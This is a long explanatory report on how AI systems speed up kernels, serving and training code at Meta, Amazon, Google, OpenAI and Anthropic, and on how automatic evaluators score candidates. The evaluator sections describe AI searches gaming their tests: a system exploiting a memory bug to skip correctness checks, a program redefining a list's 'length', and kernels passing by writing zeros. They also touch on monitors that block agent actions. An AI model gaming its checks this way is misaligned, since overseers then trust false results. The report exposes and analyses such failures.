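The gain on MTIA is by far the largest, probably because the existing code for MTIA was the weakest. NVIDIA has tuned its convolution library for years, and the KernelEvolve team also points to the less mature libraries for custom chips. A kernel that converts IDs into row numbers also gained more where the existing code was weaker. The agent's version was up to 4.07 times as fast as PyTorch on MTIA v2i, where PyTorch lacked several of the necessary operations and fell back on the CPU. On the newer v3, where PyTorch supports more of them, it was at most 1.36 times as fast.

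The gains also depend on the size of the input. On one much larger shape that Meta doesn't use in production, the convolution kernel ran at about half the speed of the workaround. Meta therefore checks the shape at run time and uses the old code wherever it is faster.

Some of the largest figures come from favourable cases. Another kernel cuts lists of user events to a maximum length, and the team reports a 9.8-times speedup for it, measured on a batch in which no list needed cutting. The speedup was 1.4 times on a production batch with lists that did, and 2 times in production end-to-end tests. The team also describes its kernels as competitive with those of human experts, but these case studies compare them with PyTorch and vendor libraries, not with kernels that Meta's experts wrote by hand.

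### The public benchmark and the production claims

KernelBench is a public set of 250 kernel problems from Stanford. Its three levels cover single operations, combinations of operations, and larger blocks of a model. KernelEvolve passed all 250. Meta's April 2026 post defines a pass as a kernel that is correct and faster than the PyTorch reference, whereas the paper presents the result as evidence of correctness. The team also generated kernels for 160 basic PyTorch operations on an NVIDIA, an AMD and an MTIA chip. All 480 were correct, but they weren't all fast. The team plots the search for six of the operations, and four of those ended up faster than PyTorch, while the addition kernel reached only 0.70 times PyTorch's speed.

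Anyone can attempt KernelBench with a rented GPU and model, although matching the score wouldn't show that the same kernels help in production. The team has published the source code for the convolution kernel, both baselines and the test scripts, so anyone with an H100 can try to reproduce that speedup.

The April post reports the two results that matter most to Meta. On NVIDIA GPUs, KernelEvolve raised the inference throughput (requests processed per second) of Andromeda, an advertising model, by over 60%. On MTIA, it raised the training throughput of another advertising model by over 25%. For the Andromeda result, Meta says the old version already used PyTorch's compiler and vendor libraries, so the baseline was optimized to some extent. Meta doesn't describe the baseline for the MTIA result.

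With 60% more throughput, the same traffic needs 37.5% fewer GPUs (1 − 1/1.6). If the gain came only from faster kernels, the kernels that KernelEvolve replaced must have taken up at least 37.5% of the running time, because speeding up a kernel can't save more time than the kernel took. Google's tiling rule, by contrast, cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. Meta doesn't say how many GPUs run Andromeda, so outsiders can't convert the 60% into money or a share of Meta's computing. They can't check the figure because the model, its traffic and its old kernels are private. They can't check the MTIA result either, because they can't get the chip.

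Meta's claim that work which took experts weeks now takes hours is also hard to check. The weeks are the team's own estimate, and neither publication reports a trial in which experts and KernelEvolve did the same job. The hours also don't include writing the documents and building the harness, and the April post thanks about ninety people. Meta can spread that work over many kernels, since it has more than 8,000 in Triton alone. When a new chip arrives, Meta expects its engineers to prepare a set of documents instead of writing thousands of kernels by hand.

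### Trainium, a custom chip that anyone can rent

Amazon rents out its own accelerator, Trainium, through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). *AccelOpt* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search loop that speeds up Trainium kernels. The project was only partly an outside effort. It had a lead author from Stanford, but six of the nine authors list AWS as an affiliation, and two of the three from Stanford did part of the work while at AWS.

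AccelOpt builds up its own notes instead of drawing on a store of expert advice about the chip. One model, the planner, reads a kernel, its profile and the notes, and proposes a change. A second model, the executor, writes the code. A third, the summarizer, compares slow and fast versions and adds a general lesson to the notes. In one case, a kernel rearranged the same matrix 16 times inside a loop. The planner proposed moving that step out of the loop, and the summarizer recorded the idea of storing a result instead of recomputing it. Each round takes six kernels, makes twelve plans for each and tries each plan twice, which gives 144 new kernels, or 2,304 per task over 16 rounds. The notes shortened the search but hardly improved its results. With them, AccelOpt needed 13 rounds to match what it otherwise found in 16.

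Zhang and colleagues also published NKIBench, a benchmark of 14 kernels from real language models. It avoids the weak-baseline problem by comparing each kernel with the limit of the chip. They calculate the minimum time the chip needs to move the data, to do the matrix multiplications and to do the remaining arithmetic. The chip can do all three at once, so the longest of these times is the minimum for the whole kernel. If the three times are 2, 3 and 1 milliseconds and the kernel takes 6, it reaches 50% of the peak.

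On Trainium 1, the kernels averaged 49% of peak before AccelOpt worked on them and 61% afterwards. On Trainium 2, the average rose from 45% to 59%. For one kernel, Amazon's tutorial includes three versions written by human experts, the best of which reaches 52.7%. AccelOpt started from the slowest, at 28.4%, and reached 54.6%. It made little progress on kernels that were already above 80%, or on one whose matrices were too narrow to fill the chip's arithmetic unit.

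Zhang and colleagues report that AccelOpt, using open models that anyone can download and run, matched Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, at one twenty-sixth of the cost. But in that comparison, Claude answered the same prompt repeatedly, without the search loop.

| Set-up | Average speedup | Model fees for all 14 kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, repeated prompts | 1.222 | $5,807 |
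| Claude Sonnet 4 inside AccelOpt | 1.226 | $1,733 |
| Open models inside AccelOpt (gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Coder-480B) | 1.230 | $223 |
| gpt-oss-120b alone inside AccelOpt | 1.235 | $139 |

The search loop therefore cut the cost by a factor of about 3.4, and the cheaper models cut it by a factor of about 7.8. The speedups are almost the same in all four rows, so the more expensive models had no real advantage on these tasks. The cheapest set-up cost about $10 per kernel, not counting the use of Trainium chips for the tests.

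The code is public, so outsiders can rent Trainium and rerun the experiments. There is also some evidence that the method transfers to other chips and kernels. AccelOpt's versions of 24 kernels for the NVIDIA H100 were on average 1.27 times as fast as the best existing Triton versions. Staff of a Stanford course used it on a Trainium convolution kernel outside the benchmark and raised the previous year's reference solution from 9.5% to 48.8% of peak performance.

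### Do the documents matter?

AccelOpt worked without expert advice on the hardware, which seems to conflict with Meta's account of MTIA, but the two systems' different starting points may explain this. Each AccelOpt search began with a working Trainium kernel, usually from Amazon's compiler, so the model had a correct example of the language. KernelEvolve often has only a PyTorch version of the operation and has to write the first MTIA kernel itself.

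Work on Huawei's Ascend chips offers a partial test. In *Beyond Experience*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), none of whom lists Huawei as an affiliation, gave a search loop called AscendEvolve a store of Huawei's programming guides, code libraries and files from the test machine. The system had to write 53 kernels at four levels of difficulty, each from a reference version of the operation. On the hardest level, it passed 35% of the test cases, compared with about 4% for Reflexion, a method in which a model learns from its own failed attempts, and about 1% for OpenEvolve, an open-source search loop. Its lead over both systems was widest on that level. On the second-hardest level, removing the document store cut AscendEvolve's score by nearly half, but even with the store it scored no higher than OpenEvolve (56.9 against 57.8).

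The documents also have to match the software version on the machine. Chen, Shen and colleagues found that a nearly identical passage for another version of Huawei's tools leads to code that looks right but doesn't compile. AscendEvolve therefore labels each document with its version and gives facts from the test machine priority over the official manuals. A company that retrieves documents for its own chip has to do similar upkeep with each release.

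*Evolution of Kernels* (Chen, Lu and Zhang, 2025) used retrieval to supply hardware documents before Meta published KernelEvolve. It did so for RISC-V, an open processor design that MTIA's small cores also use.

### Encrypted computation on rented TPUs

Google rents out its TPUs too, including the v5e, the type that ran the encryption kernels described earlier. The prompt in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* lists the chip's clock speed, its 128 MB of fast memory and 17 GB of slow memory, the transfer speeds between them, and the peak rate of each arithmetic unit. It also contains general advice, such as overlapping memory transfers with calculation, and a warning not to use a kind of memory that the chip lacks. In each round, AlphaEvolve adds one of four one-sentence suggestions, chosen at random. The kernels use JAX and Pallas, Google's public tools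 for programming TPUs, so the model may well have seen similar code in training, and a short description of the chip was enough.

The encryption group found it harder to decide what to let the search change. It first aimed AlphaEvolve at polynomial multiplication, a small part of the calculation, and the whole calculation got no faster. When the group let the search change a larger block and scored it on the complete bootstrapping step, the time fell from 10 to 5.6 milliseconds. Further changes brought it to about 4, the 2.5-fold gain reported earlier. The first tests didn't cover every value of a small lookup table, so the group had to extend them to keep the search from exploiting the gap. When the search could also change the encryption settings, a separate check confirmed that they still gave the standard 128-bit level of security.

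The three changes behind the 2.5-fold gain are public as proposed edits to jaxite, Google's open-source encryption library. Anyone can check the gain without AlphaEvolve by renting a v5e TPU and timing the library before and after each edit. Repeating the search would be harder, since an outsider would need AlphaEvolve or a similar system, up to 100 TPUs for a day, and probably a new evaluator based on the group's description.

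### Which parts were private

| | Chip | Documents | Harness | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelEvolve, training on MTIA | Private | Private | Private | Private |
| KernelEvolve, Andromeda on NVIDIA GPUs | For sale | Public manuals, plus Meta's notes and internal code | Private | Private |
| AccelOpt on Trainium | For rent | No expert advice needed | Public code | Public benchmark |
| AlphaEvolve for encryption on TPUs | For rent | Public, in the paper | Described, not fully public | Public library |

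MTIA's documents are essential to Meta's method, but they are probably the easiest of its private resources to recreate, because each chip family needs only 15 to 40 files. A company with its own chip would have to write most of them for its engineers anyway. The harness takes more work because it needs compilers, profilers and a pool of chips that all remain compatible with one another as the software changes. Lacking the workload limits outsiders the most, even when they can buy the chip. Meta obtained its largest throughput gain on NVIDIA GPUs, and an outsider with the same GPUs, the same rented model and a copy of the harness couldn't reproduce it without the Andromeda workload.

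## What do OpenAI and Anthropic report about AI improving their own serving and training code?

Serving, or inference, means running a trained model to answer users' requests. A company pays for training a model once, but the cost of serving it grows with every user. OpenAI reported twice in 2026 that its own models had made serving more efficient. Anthropic mainly reports how much Claude can speed up training code in a test, and what share of the company's research Claude carries out.

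### Splitting requests across a GPU

A GPU has thousands of computing cores that work at the same time, so the serving software cuts each request into pieces and spreads them over the cores. The GPU often can't start the next step until the slowest core has finished the current one, so dividing the work unevenly leaves other cores idle. Small pieces are easier to spread evenly, but starting each piece and collecting its result takes extra time.

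According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), the company used to cut the requests on each accelerator into a fixed number of pieces, so that large and small requests could share a GPU. No fixed number is best for every mix of requests. As an invented example, take a GPU with four cores on which each piece costs 1 millisecond on top of its calculation. One long request needs 24 milliseconds of calculation, and four short requests need 4 milliseconds each. The times in milliseconds are:

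| Pieces per request | One long request | Four short requests | Both, one after the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| 2 | 13 | 6 | 19 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| 4 if long, 1 if short | 7 | 5 | 12 |

If the software doesn't split the long request, three cores wait while the fourth works for 25 milliseconds. If it splits every request into four, the short requests spend half their time on overhead. Processing all the requests takes 12 milliseconds when the software chooses the number of pieces based on each request's length, compared with 15 for the best fixed number, so the GPU gets through the same work 1.25 times as fast.

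The gain depends on the traffic. If every request were long, four pieces would always be best and the rule would gain nothing. With nine groups of short requests for each long one, the best fixed number would be two, and the rule would be about 1.29 times as fast as always using two.

OpenAI used Codex to write its new rules. Codex is a coding agent, meaning a language model that can run programs and react to the results as well as write code. It analysed several weeks of production traffic and wrote rules for dividing and balancing the work. OpenAI reports that they increased the speed of token generation by over 20%. (Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.)

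The gain comes from rules that handle real requests, but the published evidence for it is one paragraph in a product announcement. OpenAI doesn't describe the rules, the traffic or how it measured speed. If the figure means that each GPU now produces 1.2 times as many tokens, the same traffic needs about 17% fewer GPUs (1 − 1/1.2). If it instead describes how fast one user's answer appears, the saving in GPUs could be very different.

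The old method was also fairly easy to beat. Codex replaced a single fixed number, whereas Google's tiling rule had to outperform one that experts had designed. An engineer with the same traffic records might have achieved much of the 20% by hand, and OpenAI doesn't compare the new rules with hand-written ones. Engineers were also involved, and OpenAI credits Codex with sketching approaches, setting up experiments and helping them identify which ideas deserved more work.

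### Routing, kernels and a draft model

OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (July 2026) gives a longer account of how the company used GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship model at the time, to make serving cheaper. It covers four changes but gives a figure for only two.

OpenAI also used GPT-5.6 Sol to improve how it routes requests. OpenAI first chooses where to send a request based on geography, free capacity and type of accelerator. Within a cluster, it chooses among many running copies of the model. A copy that has already processed the earlier part of a conversation can reuse that work, but it may also be the busiest. GPT-5.6 Sol analysed production traffic, found overlooked imbalances and tested new routing rules, which OpenAI continues to tune. OpenAI says these changes "dramatically reduced" the cost of serving, but gives no figure.

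The largest figure comes from the forward pass, the calculation that turns the text so far into a prediction of the next token. Even when each operation is fast, the GPU can sit idle while it waits for data or for another part of the calculation. GPT-5.6 Sol found work that the system could do in advance, skip or run in parallel. It also rewrote the kernels in OpenAI's production system, which OpenAI says it did autonomously. Together with the model's other kernel improvements, these changes cut the total cost of serving by 20%.

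If code accounts for a share *p* of the cost and becomes *s* times as fast, the overall saving is *p*(1 − 1/*s*). To save 20% overall, code that accounts for 60% of the cost has to become 1.5 times as fast, and code that accounts for 30% has to become 3 times as fast. OpenAI gives neither the share nor the speedup. Either combination would be a far larger change than Google's tiling rule, which saved 1%.

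OpenAI says the rewriting worked partly because it had trained GPT-5.6 to write kernels in Triton and Gluon, two GPU programming languages the company maintains. Meta had to supply documents about its private chip during the search, but OpenAI could train the knowledge into the model beforehand, so anyone who rents the model gets that skill too. Both languages are open source, as is FpSan, one of the tools OpenAI uses to check that the model's kernels are correct.

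The other figure comes from speculative decoding. A language model normally produces one token per forward pass. In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass. It keeps the guesses up to the first wrong one and adds one token of its own. Suppose the draft model guesses four tokens, and each guess is right with probability *a* if the ones before it were right. Then a pass produces on average

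1 + *a* + *a*² + *a*³ + *a*⁴

tokens. That is 2.77 tokens if *a* is 0.70 and 3.23 if *a* is 0.78. Leaving aside the time the draft model takes, a modest improvement in its guesses therefore yields 17% more tokens per pass.

GPT-5.6 Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the size, structure and features of its own draft model. It also launched and monitored the draft model's training, and intervened when hardware failed or training became unstable. OpenAI reports that the new draft model increased token-generation efficiency by more than 15%. OpenAI doesn't say whether this gain overlaps with the 20% cut in cost. If it doesn't, the two together reduce the cost per token by about 30% (1 − 0.8/1.15).

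Finally, for each kind of workload, GPT-5.6 Sol now generates and tests settings such as how many requests to process together and how to divide a model among GPUs. The best choice depends on the length of the prompts and answers and on how much earlier work the system can reuse. Engineers used to rely on broad rules because there were too many combinations to test systematically. OpenAI gives no figure for the gain.

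OpenAI's public prices are a poor guide to what its AI contributed. OpenAI says that Terra, a cheaper model in the GPT-5.6 family, matches GPT-5.5 on intelligence benchmarks at half the price, but that price also reflects how OpenAI trained the model and how much profit it wants. Some of the savings came from ordinary engineering changes that OpenAI doesn't credit to a model. For example, it limits each tool's output to 10,000 tokens by default, and it adds new messages to the end of a conversation without changing the earlier part, so GPUs can reuse earlier computation.

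### What only OpenAI had

Much of what OpenAI used is available to others. Competitors can buy the NVIDIA GB200 and GB300 systems it uses to serve GPT-5.5, and customers can use Codex with the same models. But the traffic, serving code and fleet belong only to OpenAI.

Whether a change was an improvement depended on the traffic. Codex needed weeks of traffic data to write the balancing rules, and GPT-5.6 Sol used traffic data to find routing problems and choose settings. Publishing the rules would be of limited help to other companies, because a company with mostly short requests would need different ones.

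The kernel work started from the serving code, which includes the large model itself. A draft model is useful only if its guesses match a particular large model's choices, so outsiders can't test the new draft model without GPT-5.6 Sol's weights (the numbers that training produces).

The fleet matters most for routing, because a laboratory that runs one copy of a model has nowhere else to send a request. OpenAI, which says it has a billion active users, can divide its traffic among many copies and see which routing rule works best. It says it measures how the system behaves in production and verifies that each change improves the whole system, which in effect makes the live service the final test of a change.

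### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic's best-known speedup comes from a test in which Claude tries to make the code that trains a small AI model run faster. Claude repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code itself. The average speedup rose from about 3 times to about 52 times within a year, while a skilled person reaches 4 times within a working day.

If a program can be made to run 52 times as fast, at least 98% of its original running time was avoidable. Such waste can have several sources at once. For example, if a program uses only one of a processor's 16 cores, using all of them could make it up to 16 times as fast, and making each core's work 3.25 times as fast would bring the total to 52. Anthropic warns in a footnote that the 52-fold figure isn't a real-world training speedup, and that the comparisons between models and with a person are more informative.

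Mythos Preview's 52-fold speedup is hard to compare with a person's 4-fold speedup, because speedups multiply. Someone who makes a program 4 times as fast in each of three rounds ends up with a program 64 times as fast. By that measure, Mythos Preview did the equivalent of almost three rounds of the human's work, which is less than the ratio of 52 to 4 suggests. But later rounds are usually harder, because the earlier ones use up the easy improvements. Anthropic doesn't say how far a person would get in a week, or how long Claude worked.

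For this test score, Anthropic published only the averages, the estimate for a human and a short description. Its article doesn't include the starting code or name the hardware, so an outsider couldn't rerun the task from it. Publishing the task would fix that, but later models could then learn good solutions from their training data.

### Repairs to Anthropic's live systems

Some of Anthropic's evidence comes from its live infrastructure, although it concerns reliability more than speed. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in Anthropic's API, the interface through which customers' programs use Claude. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic says the work wouldn't have happened without Claude, so the estimate doesn't represent labor the company saved. Anthropic doesn't say how common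 the errors were, so the benefit to customers is hard to judge.

In another case, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, then reproduced the problem and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally take two to three days. Claude could run those tests only because it had access to the cluster and the failing jobs.

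Anthropic also uses Claude to review changes to its code. When Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. This is also a test score, although the test used real cases. Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raised, which matters because a reviewer that flagged every change would have caught all the bugs.

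### How Claude rated Claude's share of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

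Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5, so roughly two thirds of the work was at AL3.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method in more detail. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It arranged them in a tree of 542 categories, including 378 at the most detailed level. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

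The jump from under 1% to 26% partly reflects where the scale separates AL3 from AL4. If an engineer used to give Claude ten instructions to complete a task and now gives it one, the task moves from AL3, which the headline figure excludes, to AL4, which it counts in full, although Claude may have written nearly all the code both times. Because so much work is at AL3, a moderate improvement in the model can move many tasks to AL4 within months. The total also depends on how the index weights the categories, because a rare kind of task and a common one may take very different amounts of time.

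The sampled tasks come from July, so if Anthropic used the same list to rate February's work, the February figure would also leave out any work that was common in February but had disappeared by July.

Using Claude to rate Claude could also bias the result. Anthropic acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. An earlier test gives some reassurance about Claude as a judge. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, asked Claude for a next step, and had another copy of Claude compare it with the researcher's. The judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

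So the judge didn't simply favour AI over people. But in that test it could see how each session ended, whereas the index relies on written records. These may contain everything an agent did but little of what a person thought about or decided in conversation, which could make Claude's share look larger than it was.

The index therefore measures a share of work and doesn't show how much faster any training or serving code became. Anthropic published its method and overall results but keeps the underlying records private. Neither Raj nor Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives a separate figure for infrastructure. In *When AI Builds AI*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

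The newest evidence is a report that METR published in November 2026 after studying Anthropic's internal data. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the report puts the company's pace of AI development at about twice that of a year earlier. Anthropic removed much of the detail before publication. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would give away commercial secrets and help others go faster. The same reasoning would apply to details of individual infrastructure gains.

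### Thirty thousand agents at once

Anthropic also reported that in August 2026, about 30,000 of its agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. It analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made that month. If they all came from this platform, that averages about 1,100 decisions a day for each of the 30,000 agents running at any one time.

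Running agents on this scale requires other software to monitor them. An online monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, usually within seconds. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in the month. A second system reviews past actions and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a human reviewer. An organisation wanting to let agents change its own production code would need some version of these checks, as well as the agents and the computing power to run them.

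OpenAI said in April that more than 85% of its staff used Codex every week, including people in finance and communications. An employee who asks Codex one question a week counts the same as one who keeps fifty agents running all week, so the figure gives little idea of how much work the agents do.

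## How much depends on the automatic test that scores each candidate?

In Google's scheduler search, Meta's kernel search and Anthropic's training-code task, an automatic evaluator scored every attempt. A search loop keeps whatever its evaluator scores highest, and people read only a few of the candidates. If the evaluator contains a mistake, programs that benefit from it often beat correct ones, because a program that skips work runs faster.

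KernelBench, the public set of problems on which Meta reported a perfect score, contained such a mistake. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026), Agarwal, Garg and Singhal tested 60 of its single-operation problems. On four of them, the correctness check accepted an output of all zeros. In the 16-bit format they used, the check allows each number to differ from the correct one by about 0.01. One of the four problems is softmax, which turns a row of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The rows have 393,216 numbers, so a typical correct share is about 0.0000025, which is well within 0.01 of zero.

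Two incorrect softmax kernels passed the automatic test. One worked on chunks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. It scored a 1.74-fold speedup, and Agarwal and colleagues took it for their best result for two days. The other wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored a 283-fold speedup. They investigated it only because no GPU could move the data that fast. KernelBench's separate cheating detector missed both kernels because it looks for calls to ready-made libraries. Neither kernel came from a search that rewarded high scores. A loop that kept the fastest of thousands of variants would probably find such gaps in the test more often.

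Even an evaluator without bugs can pick the wrong winner, because running times vary from one measurement to the next. Suppose a loop produces 1,000 kernels that are exactly as fast as the old one, and the timing error has a standard deviation of 2%. The best of the 1,000 will appear about 6.5% faster on average. Timing the winner again removes this bias. Three of the speedups that Agarwal and colleagues first recorded did not hold up in a clean second timing.

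### What an evaluator has to get right

An evaluator has to be fast, because a search may need thousands of scores. That often means testing something smaller than the real thing, like the shortened simulations in the cache-policy search. It also has to resemble real use, or the search will optimize for the wrong conditions. The final test needs cases that weren't used in the search, since a program can score well on those it was tuned on by fitting their peculiarities. The evaluator also has to reject wrong answers, including those that are wrong in ways its author didn't expect.

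For the last of these, Agarwal and colleagues propose checks that would have caught both softmax kernels. The first measures the error relative to the size of the correct output, so tiny outputs get a tiny tolerance. The second counts how much of the output the kernel wrote. The third tests for a property every correct answer must have, such as softmax rows adding to 1. They also time each kernel again in a separate process. After these checks, 22 of the kernels GPT-5.6 wrote for 56 problems were faster than the best PyTorch baseline, with a median speedup of 1.235.

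An evaluator can also reject good candidates. Agarwal and colleagues counted ten measurement errors of their own in 19 experiments, and two of those errors hid real gains. In one, they gave the old and new versions of a convolution different random weights, so three correct kernels appeared to be wrong by 140%. They found four of the ten errors by running a known-good kernel through the whole test. The first draft of their own problem set repeated KernelBench's mistake by including a problem whose largest correct output was barely above the tolerance.

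*FlashInfer-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the kernels that serve language models, adds two requirements for production use. The task needs a precise specification that covers details such as memory layout and supported shapes, and engineers need a quick way to install a candidate and remove it if it fails.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known failure of an evaluator in this field involved the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. The system writes kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming GPUs, and Sakana reported that these kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as common PyTorch operations. Outside users ran the published kernels and soon found that at least one was slower than the code it was supposed to replace.

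Sakana acknowledged the problem within days. It said the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, along with other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company said it had made the evaluation code more robust and would revise its paper.

A memory error of this kind can be simple. Suppose an evaluator runs the old kernel, stores the answer in the GPU's memory, and then has the new kernel write its output to the same block of memory. A new kernel that does nothing leaves the correct answer in place and finishes almost instantly, so it passes the correctness check and is credited with an enormous speedup. Filling that memory with random values before each run would prevent this.

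Sakana's researchers later published a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench. In *FastKernels* (2026), Oliaro, Lee and colleagues credit it with addressing KernelBench's numerical problems and openings for cheating. *LLM4LLM* (2026), by Zeng, Yang and colleagues, reports a more recent score for the AI CUDA Engineer. On KernelBench's second level, 82% of its kernels were correct, and the geometric mean speedup, an average less affected by a few extreme values, was 1.21. This speedup isn't directly comparable with the one in the original announcement, which used different tasks, but it is close to what Agarwal and colleagues found for GPT-5.6 after their checks.

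After installing its scheduling rule, Google measured how much capacity the rule recovered. That measurement would have exposed an exploit like this one, because a rule whose score came only from a flaw in the fleet simulator would have recovered none. Sakana published its speedups before anyone had used the kernels in a working system.

The choice of average also affects how impressive a speedup looks. For one set of 100 kernels, Zeng and colleagues report an arithmetic mean speedup of 22.2, a geometric mean of 2.7 and a median of 1.7. The arithmetic mean is so much higher because a few kernels had very large speedups.

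### Finding out what to ask for

An evaluator with no bugs can also reward the wrong thing, because its author hasn't yet worked out what counts as a good answer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a study of people who use AlphaEvolve, is the best evidence on how long this takes. A team at Google DeepMind first spent nine months developing an interface with Google's own experts, who needed many months to discover the hidden constraints in their problems.

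The team then gave the interface to 11 mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe. Some rarely wrote code and others were fluent in Python. Over three months they created more than 2,300 experiments, an average of about 210 each. The researchers interviewed them after three to four weeks, and analysed the experiment logs and messages in a chat channel that the participants shared with AlphaEvolve's developers.

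Cheating was a frequent problem, even though AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluator. In one experiment, it wrote a program that returned a new type of list whose "length" had a different meaning, so an evaluator that checked the length could get a false value. The interface included a second AI system that looked for known loopholes before each experiment. It caught many common ones, but new ones still appeared during the searches. Participants got used to running a short experiment, seeing what the search exploited, fixing the evaluator and repeating the process before they ran searches lasting several days.

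Other changes made the score a better guide to progress. One participant wanted to slice all the edges of a geometric figure with as few flat cuts as possible. A score that counts only the cuts is the same for nearly every program, so it doesn't show whether a change has brought the search closer to a solution with one fewer cut. The participant and the developers discussed giving partial credit to solutions that sliced most of the edges, but the participant warned that slicing 99% of them is a very different problem from slicing all of them. They settled on a large penalty for each missed edge, so the search could pass through imperfect solutions while still favoring complete ones.

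The study is clearly limited as evidence of how much work evaluators take. It shows that people rework their evaluators repeatedly, but it doesn't report how many hours that took. It also had no comparison group, and the participants had help from the developers and no strict limit on computing.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, the November 2025 study that applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, reports a much shorter preparation time of up to a few hours per problem on average. Mathematical problems tend to come with an exact definition of success, and the study's four researchers had a lot of experience with the system. One of them, Adam Zsolt Wagner, also co-wrote the user study. They say they got better at prompting AlphaEvolve with practice, and that experts in a problem always got much better results than non-experts. So the months in the user study probably include a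 lot of time spent learning the tool, which doesn't have to be repeated for each new problem.

They also describe a "cheating phenomenon". One source was "leaky" verifiers, which tested a condition at a limited number of points when it had to hold at infinitely many. Suppose a function has to be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function cos(200π*x*) passes because it equals 1 at every one of those points, but it equals −1 halfway between them. Checking at random points would expose this function, though a narrower dip could still get through. Loopholes also came from unreliable answers when the evaluator relied on cheap language models.

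When a score gave too little direction, they used something similar to the partial credit in the user study. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than counting the touching pairs, because it improves as cylinders move closer, even before they touch.

### From a fast kernel to a fast model

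Most kernel benchmarks time a kernel on its own, with artificial inputs. Companies care about how fast a whole model runs under real requests, and several papers from 2026 measure how much the two differ.

Zeng and colleagues describe a kernel for a convolution layer that was much faster than the original when tested on its own but made the complete model slower. In the test, both versions had to fetch their input from slow memory, and the new kernel did this more efficiently. In the model, the previous layer had just produced the input, so it was still in fast memory and the advantage disappeared. Another kernel read beyond the end of its input. This caused no error in the separate test because the neighbouring memory happened to be readable, but the same mistake can crash a full model. Zeng and colleagues also point out that a kernel for reading a prompt may be useless for writing the answer,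 because the model then handles one token at a time.

The LLM4LLM system uses the complete model as the final test. A user supplies a script that runs the model on typical requests. The system finds the parts that take the most time, records their real inputs, and searches for faster kernels. It then installs each promising kernel in the model, runs the script again, and keeps the kernel only if the output is still correct and the total time falls by at least a set amount.

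This method sped up all ten language models that Zeng and colleagues tried. The geometric mean speedup was 3.91 on an NVIDIA A100 GPU and 6.98 on an H100. The mean speedups for the four transformers were only about 2.2 and 2.5. The other models used less common designs, and some sped up more than 20-fold. The baseline, PyTorch without its compiler, was weak. The new kernels were competitive with expert-written attention kernels in some settings and slower in others. Zeng and colleagues don't report what share of the kernels that passed in isolation also passed in the model. They tested on single GPUs, without the mix of requests from many users that a company's servers have to handle.

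*FastKernels* gives the clearest figures for how much of a kernel's speedup carries over to the whole model. Oliaro and colleagues, from the cloud company Snowflake and several universities, built 384 tasks from 47 real model designs. They compared new kernels with those in production software and also ran them inside complete models. They set the allowed error by running the unchanged model twice and measuring how much its outputs varied. Five AI agents spent 6,900 agent-hours on the tasks. Speedups were 1.6x to 6.6x for individual kernels but at most 1.25x for whole models, and only 20% of the sets of winning kernels ran correctly without changes.

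Some of this shrinkage is unavoidable because a kernel accounts for only part of a model's running time, but kernels also interfered with one another. When the agent's own smaller kernels replaced the standard ones inside large blocks that had won in isolation, 37% of those blocks broke. The agents' ranking also changed. Claude Code matched or beat its rival KDA on every kind of kernel in isolation, but KDA scored three times as high in complete models.

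For *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba recorded what ran on production clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators and selected 30 operations in 440 shapes as test cases. Each operation counts towards the final score in proportion to the GPU time it uses, so one type of attention makes up 36% of the score. They compared each kernel with a theoretical limit for the chip, as NKIBench does for Trainium. The agents couldn't see the limits or the names of the production kernels, so they couldn't look up the answers.

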